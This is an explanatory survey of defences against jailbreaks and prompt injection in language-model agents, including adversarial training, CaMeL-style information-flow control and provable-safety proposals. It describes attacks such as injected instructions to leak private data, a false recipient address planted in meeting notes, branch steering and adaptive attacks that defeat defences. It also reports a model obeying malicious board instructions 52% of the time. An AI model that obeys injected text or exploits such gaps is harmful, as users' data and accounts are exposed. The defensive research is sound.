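OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The attacks were not limited to a fixed list, but GPT-Red had finished its own training, so only GPT-5.6 was still learning. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, OpenAI's term for users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI calls injections from third parties indirect.

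That 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. In a different kind of test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a browsing task in which it could find a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The model followed the instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. It does indicate that a model can resist one attacker almost perfectly and still have a serious weakness elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also trained against automated attackers, did not follow the instructions in any sample.

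### Separating instructions from data

Adversarial training needs a definition of the right response to an injection. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, provides one by ranking instructions according to their source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text from web pages, files and tools comes last. The training examples combine instructions from different levels. If a shop tells its assistant to discuss only orders and a customer asks for replies in Spanish, the requests are compatible, so the model learns to follow both. If the customer asks it to disregard the shop's rules, the model learns to refuse. If a web page contains a command that conflicts with the user's task, the model learns to ignore the command and continue the task.

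In StruQ, a method from 2024, the software around the model puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted text into separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any such markers from the untrusted text so that an attacker cannot fake the start of a new instruction. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with injected instructions in the untrusted text, where the correct output answers only the trusted instruction.

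SecAlign builds on StruQ with preference training. Each training example contains a prompt with an injected instruction and two answers, one to the real task and one to the injection. DPO makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable. StruQ only trains the model to imitate the first kind of answer, which can leave the model fairly likely to produce the second.

Both methods separate instructions from data, as the remedy for SQL injection does. A database enforces that separation in code, but a language model is only trained to follow the markers, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues got past both StruQ and a later version of SecAlign.

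A strict separation would also interfere with some legitimate work. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps in its documentation, which are instructions in a file from a third party. A model that ignores all such instructions cannot do the job. The model could instead follow only the instructions it judges to serve the user's purpose, but an attacker can try to write one that appears to. This is a good reason to also limit what the agent can do if the model judges wrongly.

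### Training the model's activations

Some methods train the model's internal activations instead of rewarding or imitating text, as the methods so far do. One is circuit breaking, which is also used to suppress hazardous knowledge. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones, while its activations on harmless text stay close to the original. When the model starts on a harmful answer, it may then break off or produce nonsense, however the user obtained the answer. This makes the method less dependent on recognising particular jailbreaks, though Nasr and colleagues defeated it too.

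Latent adversarial training applies the min-max idea inside the network. The attacker changes the activations, within a size limit, instead of the prompt. Because activations are continuous, the attacker can calculate which small change does the most damage rather than search through wordings. Any jailbreak has to act through the activations, so a model that resists all changes up to the limit should also resist every prompt whose effect stays within it. However, a prompt may have a larger effect, and some of the training goes toward resisting changes that no prompt could cause.

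Activation Consistency Training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses pairs of prompts. One is clean and the other is the same prompt with an attack added, which the researchers call wrapped. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is an openly harmful request and the wrapped one is a disguised version. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is an ordinary task and the wrapped one has an injection in its data. ACT minimises

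Σ ‖*h*_new(wrapped) − *h*_old(clean)‖²

where *h*_old are the activations of the original model, *h*_new those of the model in training, and the sum runs over all layers and the last few tokens before the model begins to respond. These tokens, typically about six, only mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, so they are the same in both prompts. If the wrapped prompt leads to the same activations there as the clean one, the model should respond in the same way, by refusing the request or doing the task. It follows that ACT cannot teach a model to refuse something it would do if asked openly.

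Shah and colleagues tested ACT on five open-weight reasoning models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. They compared it with BCT, which trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the full reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the clean one. Both methods used the same training pairs, about 100 for jailbreaks and 500 for injections, along with harmless prompts to preserve normal behaviour. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request and eight at each injection task. The table gives the percentage of requests or tasks for which at least one attempt worked.

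| Model | Jailbreaks: untreated | BCT | ACT | Injections: untreated | BCT | ACT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 100 | 81 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 96 | 94 | 59 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | 91 | 42–43 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 100 | 98–100 | 96–100 |

ACT did very well against jailbreaks on three models and clearly better than BCT on four. It was trained on a fixed set of attacks, so a defence trained this way can still work if the training changes something that many attacks have in common. ACT was much weaker against injections and hardly helped Gemma resist them.

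Static tests would not have shown this. With a fixed list of injections, ACT cut the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 65% to 0.7%. The attacker model succeeded on 59% of tasks within eight attempts, or about 11% per attempt if the attempts were independent. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT beat ACT on all three fixed lists of injections but did worse against the adaptive attacker. SecAlign did far worse than either on the static tests for Qwen3-8B, but its developers designed it for models that do not write out their reasoning, and Shah and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair.

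A further experiment suggests why ACT resists jailbreaks. The researchers replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the untreated model had already decided to comply. Most BCT models then gave the harmful answer, while ACT models refused at least 98% of the time. With ACT, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning begins, so manipulating the reasoning has less effect.

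The researchers also found that much of the change is a shift in one direction at each layer. Adding this direction to the activations of the untreated Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made it comply with most of them. The effect was only partial in three of the five models, but ACT probably still offers little protection for open-weight models, since anyone who can edit the activations can try the same subtraction. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to the weights, further fine-tuning, or agents that read untrusted material over many steps.

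### Results for the newest models

The best-known figure for a current model comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques for robustness, but the size of the gap also depends on the prompts used. In related tests in the system card, on biology, violence and cybersecurity, attacker models wrote prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI notes, those models' lower scores are expected. If the cyber tests used similar prompts, part of the difference between 59% and 91.5% reflects the choice of prompts. A strength of the system card's tests is that half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

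OpenAI also let attackers hold a conversation with the model and change their approach after each reply. A model passes this test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacks it receives. GPT-6 Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite unlike those used in training. This is better evidence of general robustness than a score on a fixed list of attacks. All the system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model, so an attacker in real use would face more obstacles.

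In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect prompt injection attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about 18. Results were less reassuring in a test with the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had tuned them to Astra. An attacker who did so would probably succeed more often.

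Robustness does not automatically carry over from one model to the next, so developers have to train and test for it each time. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI said it then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the results of its standard safety tests as "mixed" compared with the previous Mythos.

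Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current public model, had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Separate classifiers do that blocking, so the figure is weak evidence of what the model itself has learned to refuse and cannot be compared with OpenAI's 91.5%.

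### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so any claim of robustness also needs a measure of how well the model still does legitimate work. In Shah and colleagues' injection tests, BCT appeared to be the better defence for Phi-4-reasoning, but the BCT model's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks had fallen from 69.6% to 6.7%.

ACT has a milder drawback, but one that a developer would notice. After ACT training against jailbreaks, the five models scored between 2.7 and 7.9 percentage points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. BCT lowered their scores by at most 2.4 points. On GPT-OSS-20B, ACT was better at stopping injections, but the BCT model was more likely to complete the user's task while under attack. In 69% of cases, at least one of the BCT model's eight attempts completed the task without obeying the injection,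 compared with 40% for ACT. For that model, a developer would choose ACT to prevent hijacks, but might reasonably choose BCT if completing the task matters more.

OpenAI says that GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 more robust without affecting its normal capabilities, and it checked for this with tests for unnecessary refusals. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was more helpful with legitimate ones. If so, the training made the model better at telling the two apart rather than more cautious with all requests.

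Harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones in cybersecurity, because a request to find a flaw can look the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted. With GPT-6.2, it tightened the default limits on riskier cybersecurity help. Infobae reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, even though they are better at finding and exploiting flaws.

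Developers can soften the trade-off by using information about the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so most users avoid the strictest limits. This relies on OpenAI identifying the right accounts, and an attacker with a clean record would face the looser limits.

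## Restricting what an agent can do with untrusted input

Training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but even GPT-6 Astra sometimes follows one. A developer can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do. The strictest designs of this kind have stopped all or nearly all attacks in published tests, but they have also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks.

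The assumption is reasonable because a model receives both instructions and data as tokens. The remedy for SQL injection relies on a grammar that separates commands from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe, 2026) points out that ordinary language has no such grammar, and concludes that the separation has to happen outside the model. A hijacked agent does damage through its actions, such as making a payment or deleting a record, so the software that carries out those actions is a good place to prevent that damage.

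### Simpler restrictions

Secure by design requires giving each component only the permissions it needs, a principle from the 1970s called least privilege. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read the mailbox, but not to send or delete anything. Progent, a system from 2025, applies the principle to every tool call. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with which inputs, and ordinary code enforces them.

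Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on an agent built on a small open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. They then wrote an attack to trick the rule-writing model into permitting the malicious action, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because disguising the injection as harmless probably also made the agent less likely to obey it.

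Rules about individual calls can also miss an attack that uses a call some users need. In one test in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), some users want to email a certain person, while in other tasks an attacker injects instructions to send that same person a message the attacker wrote. A rule that allows emails to that address therefore allows the attacker's message too.

Sandboxing runs the agent, or the code it writes, in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. This can limit the damage from destructive code, but it does not check the content of permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message.

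Other designs restrict how information moves inside the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
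| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
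| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Supply false values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Supply false values or text |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

An action selector suits a shop's chatbot that only has to look up orders or link to a settings page, but it would be of little use for sorting a folder of documents by subject. A fixed plan is more flexible, but an injection can still cause harm using the actions in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has committed to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

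### How CaMeL works

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to let an assistant act on private data without obeying whatever instructions appear in the emails it reads. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in the design and built CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to close it, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL handles a request in four steps.

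1. **Planning.** A privileged model receives the user's request, without any emails, files or web pages, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The program sets out which tools to use, in what order and under what conditions.
2. **Reading.** Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address. The privileged model never sees the value.
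3. **Tracking.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches tags to every value. The tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from untrusted text counts as untrusted too.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a policy that lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

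No language model takes part in the final check, so an attacker cannot talk it into an exception.

### An example: sending a file from meeting notes

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model might write this program:

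```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

Now suppose that an attacker has been able to edit the notes. The outcome depends on what the attacker writes.

| Hostile text in the notes | What happens | Outcome |
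|---|---|---|
| An order to forward every file to the attacker | The quarantined model reads it but has no tools, and the program is already fixed | Separating the two models stops the attack |
| A false address for Bob | The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, tagged as coming from the notes | The policy refuses to send the file or asks the user |
| The name of a different document | The program fetches the wrong file | Bob receives it, if the policy lets him read it |

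The original dual LLM design does not stop the false address attack. The plan already says to send a file to the address in the notes, so the attacker does not need to change the plan. CaMeL stops this attack in the checking step, using the tag from the tracking step.

But Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so it gets the same tag. If the user has already listed it as trusted, CaMeL can send the file without asking. Otherwise the user has to approve the address, and may approve a false one that looks right.

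CaMeL can miss a manipulation that makes the agent use the wrong document. Attackers can also tamper with text that the agent only passes on, for example by planting a false statement in a document that the user wants summarised. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent such attacks. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape. In one, an attacker's data causes an error at a certain point in the program, and someone who can observe whether the later steps ran may learn something about a private value.

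### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. *AgentDojo* (2024) pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting, and checks the state of the simulated applications to see which the agent achieved. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025).

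CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report these results, which come from CaMeL's own developers. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Other teams have confirmed CaMeL's security but not its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. In the same comparison, Progent completed 59 tasks, but 24 attacks succeeded against it.

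Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without any attack, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 of the other tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. In at least 17 more, CaMeL's policies blocked a harmless plan, which a stronger model would not necessarily prevent.

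CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks is more trustworthy than most such results on a fixed list of attacks, because the injected text never reaches the model that writes the plan, however an attacker rewords it. That guarantee covers only which actions the agent can take and in what order. How well CaMeL protects the values in those actions depends on its policies and the user's approvals, and neither has faced the kind of determined, adaptive attack that broke most of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

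### Later work on information flow

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and carries the labels along as it combines or transforms the data. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced soon after CaMeL, uses one label for trust and one for secrecy. When an agent combines two pieces of data, *a* and *b*, the labels of the result follow two rules:

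trusted(*a*, *b*) = trusted(*a*) and trusted(*b*)

readers(*a*, *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

One untrusted email therefore makes any summary based on it untrusted. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both.

These rules would block most of an ordinary agent's useful work, because reading a single email would make everything the agent did afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, so it can react to what it learns. For example, if a user asks it to schedule any meeting proposed in recent emails, a quarantined model can answer yes or no to whether the emails propose one. The planning model is allowed to see that answer, because a yes or no can hardly contain an instruction.

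This deliberately weakens the trust rule, since an attacker can still influence the answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees in this way to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine these exceptions most closely.

In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies off and none with them on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. With policies on and no attack, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 70% to 99% for the ordinary agent. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's lowest figure from 41% to 68%.

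Labelling was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to decide which types to trust without knowing which ones attackers will use.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which runs the checks before the program starts. The agent writes code in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can determine which parts of a program have access to files or the network. The compiler rejects any code that could pass secret data to a part with such access. Two models were tested in 131 trials each, and neither leaked any secrets. Without this protection, they leaked secrets in 1.5% and 8.4% of trials. On AgentDojo, TACIT blocked all but one injection. The compiler can't check commands that the agent runs outside Scala,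 so the researchers recommend adding a sandbox.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, also checks plans in advance, but against rules about order and completeness. For instance, it can require an agent to get approval before cutting a computer off the network, or to eventually close every incident it opens. CaMeL cannot easily express such rules because it checks each call separately.

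Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planning model is not allowed to see the screen and has to anticipate what might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan with many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if there is one. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

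It also exposed a new weakness, called branch steering. An attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent follows a legitimate branch of its plan and clicks on the advertisement. CaMeL's policies are little help here because "click at this point on the screen" has no meaning that a policy can check, unlike "send this file to this address".

Agents that work in teams or remember things between requests give an injection more time and more places to act. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers hostile text in a database that passes from one agent to another. *SPA* (2026) covers agents that store data for later requests, and keeps the labels on that data so that untrusted text is not later treated as trusted.

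### Checking the output in ordinary code

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared defences inside the model with a check outside it. The lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The researchers gave a chatbot hidden instructions containing three secrets, including a password-like token and an access code. A second AI system tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and building on the most successful ones.

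The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. In the main test, each defence faced up to 500 rounds, but testing stopped early if an attack scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for severity. A score that high usually meant all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---:|
| Screening of the user's messages by patterns and a separate model | 39 |
| Security rules in the hidden instructions | 49 |
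| Markers around the user's messages | 84 |
| A stated ranking of instructions by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of the above combined | None in 500 |

The output filter is simple code that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. Neither configuration with the filter leaked anything in repeated runs. The paper reports a total of 15,000 attacks, but it describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

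Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself leaked, some more than others. Without the filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but never one of the secrets. Several weak defences together therefore worked much better than any of them alone.

The task was very narrow and suited the filter, because the secrets were three fixed strings that the developer knew in advance. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks looked for exact matches. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret the model spelled out letter by letter or encoded could have passed the filter without being counted. The chatbot also had no tools, and the attacks came from its user rather than from a third party's web page or email.

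For agents too, a check in ordinary code works well when developers can say exactly what it should block. They can specify a password or a list of approved bank accounts, but not "private information" in general. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, so that there is nothing to extract.

### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback is that the agent can no longer do some tasks. AgentDojo understates this because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require this. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except in the last row.

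| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter (the agent chooses its tools at the start) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT (an initial plan that the agent can revise) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (training only, on a Llama model) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

In the main comparison, CaMeL could not be hijacked, but only because it completed no tasks with any of the four models. The model trained with a version of SecAlign looks like the best compromise here. However, Li and colleagues used a standard attack that they call weak against the newest models, and Nasr and colleagues beat the SecAlign defence with adaptive attacks.

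How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on its job. An assistant that sends out a daily schedule loses little, because it needs the same few steps every time. An agent that installs software by following someone else's instructions cannot work from a fixed plan, because its steps depend on those instructions.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. TACIT needs about 1,000 lines of reusable code, plus a few hundred for each new area of use. Progent has a language model write the policies, which saves human effort but gives attackers a model to target. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Every policy relies on correct labels, and most systems trust whatever the user types. If an attacker persuades a user to paste in hostile text, that text reaches the planning model as a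 trusted request.

When a policy does not settle whether an action is allowed, the usual solution is to ask the user. Willison worries that people who face constant requests for approval will end up saying yes to everything, and Odersky and colleagues say that users tend to ignore such requests in practice. Even an attentive user can miss an attack, such as the emails Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, which carry stolen data in invisible characters.

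Benchmarks rarely capture the risk that users will tire of approval requests, because no real users take part. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents a system that completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent, and far more than CaMeL. But the test assumed that the user approved every disclosure of data, and such a user would also approve disclosures triggered by an attacker.

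## Designs that aim to prove a system safe

CaMeL's plan stays the same however an attacker words an injection, so nobody has to test every wording. A mathematical proof can give this kind of assurance more widely, because it covers every input it describes, including ones no attacker has thought of yet. AI now writes such proofs for ordinary software at a useful scale. Nothing comparable exists for the behaviour of a frontier model, mainly because nobody can state precisely enough what a proof should show.

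### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They note that users found ways round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of testing. They want developers to give such systems a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

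Suppose an AI controls the heating of a chemical reactor that is now at 140°C. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 150°C. The world model predicts that full heating raises the temperature by between 2 and 4 degrees a minute. If the AI proposes three minutes of full heating, the verifier rejects the plan, because the temperature could reach 152°C. It accepts two minutes, because the temperature could then reach at most 148°C. The world model only needs to give a range that always contains the true temperature, rather than predict it exactly.

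The proof does not show that the world model is right. If a blocked cooling pipe makes the temperature rise by 6 degrees a minute, two minutes of heating will break the limit even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof also does not cover hazards that the specification leaves out, such as excess pressure.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

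(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests a design that needs guarantees over only a few steps. The verifier looks a few steps ahead and checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the next steps would make that recovery impossible, the backup takes over.

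In this arrangement, the AI can be a large neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks the AI's proposals, not its weights. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Ammann and others, calls the check a gatekeeper. The AI must submit a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper lets the solution take effect only if the proof is valid.

### Certified robustness

Some guarantees apply to a neural network's own outputs. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, protects an image classifier against small changes to the image. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image shifts the range of likely noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new range overlaps with the old one, so the share of copies given each label can change by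 only a limited amount.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far. The winning label cannot change as long as the altered image is within a distance *R* of the original, where

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the winning label's share of the votes and *p*₂ is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

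Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 such values, so an attacker who spread a change of 0.64 evenly over them would alter each by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave the correct label, guaranteed out to a distance of 0.5, for 49% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

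Even for images, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong, because the software estimates the vote shares from a sample. The certificate also shows only that a label is stable, and a stable label can be incorrect. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by looking for altered images for which the smoothed classifier certifies the wrong label.

Language is much harder because the size of a change to the text doesn't reliably show how much its meaning changes. Deleting "not" from a safety instruction reverses the advice. A harmful request translated into French is just as harmful, even though nearly every token is different. A certificate might cover every prompt that differs from a given one by up to three words, but a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt. Researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective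 Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but they still have to describe each region mathematically. Describing the possible rewordings of a request this way is as hard as it is in adversarial training.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since proposed changing what the AI is trained to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that the main danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. It would generate theories about the world and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They foresee using it to help scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and help researchers build more advanced AI safely. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in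 June 2025 to develop the system.

LawZero's design changes both the training data and the training signal. If the internet were full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each page into a record that a certain source made the claim at a certain time, which is true even if the claim is false. The system would then judge separately whether the Earth is flat by weighing all the evidence.

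The training signal must never depend on what happens after someone acts on a prediction. A system that earned reward whenever its election forecasts came true might learn to publish forecasts that swing elections. The 2025 proposal would avoid this by having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it has no influence, though such predictions could be less accurate when people do act on them. In the later version, training involves working out what would happen if the system gave each of several possible answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting these hypothetical cases right is an open problem.

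Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a formal argument. They consider a predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the predictor itself estimates to be too risky. To cause serious harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

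P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Before any training, all possible predictors can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

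These numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect both quantities to be small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. *C* is more worrying because training regularly finds networks that would almost never arise by chance, including every network that can write English. The argument therefore depends on training not favouring a dangerous predictor over a harmless one that fits the data equally well. The ban on rewarding consequences removes one obvious cause of such a bias, but there could be others nobody has identified.

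The theorem also has a narrow scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the theorem is not an absolute guarantee and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The technical paper also leaves out prompt injection, and it specifies what converting the training data must achieve without providing a finished method. These limits matter for the most immediate use of a Scientist AI, as a guardrail that checks another system's actions. Such a guardrail would be an active safeguard in Kletz's terms, and attackers would try to fool it like any other.

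Critics doubt that a system without goals would be safe or competitive. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. It also argues that a system cannot identify causes from observations alone, so labs that let their AI experiment will stay ahead. A commenter replies that some of the missing knowledge is easy to supply, such as the fact that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues (2025) answer that a predictor can help design good experiments for others to carry out.

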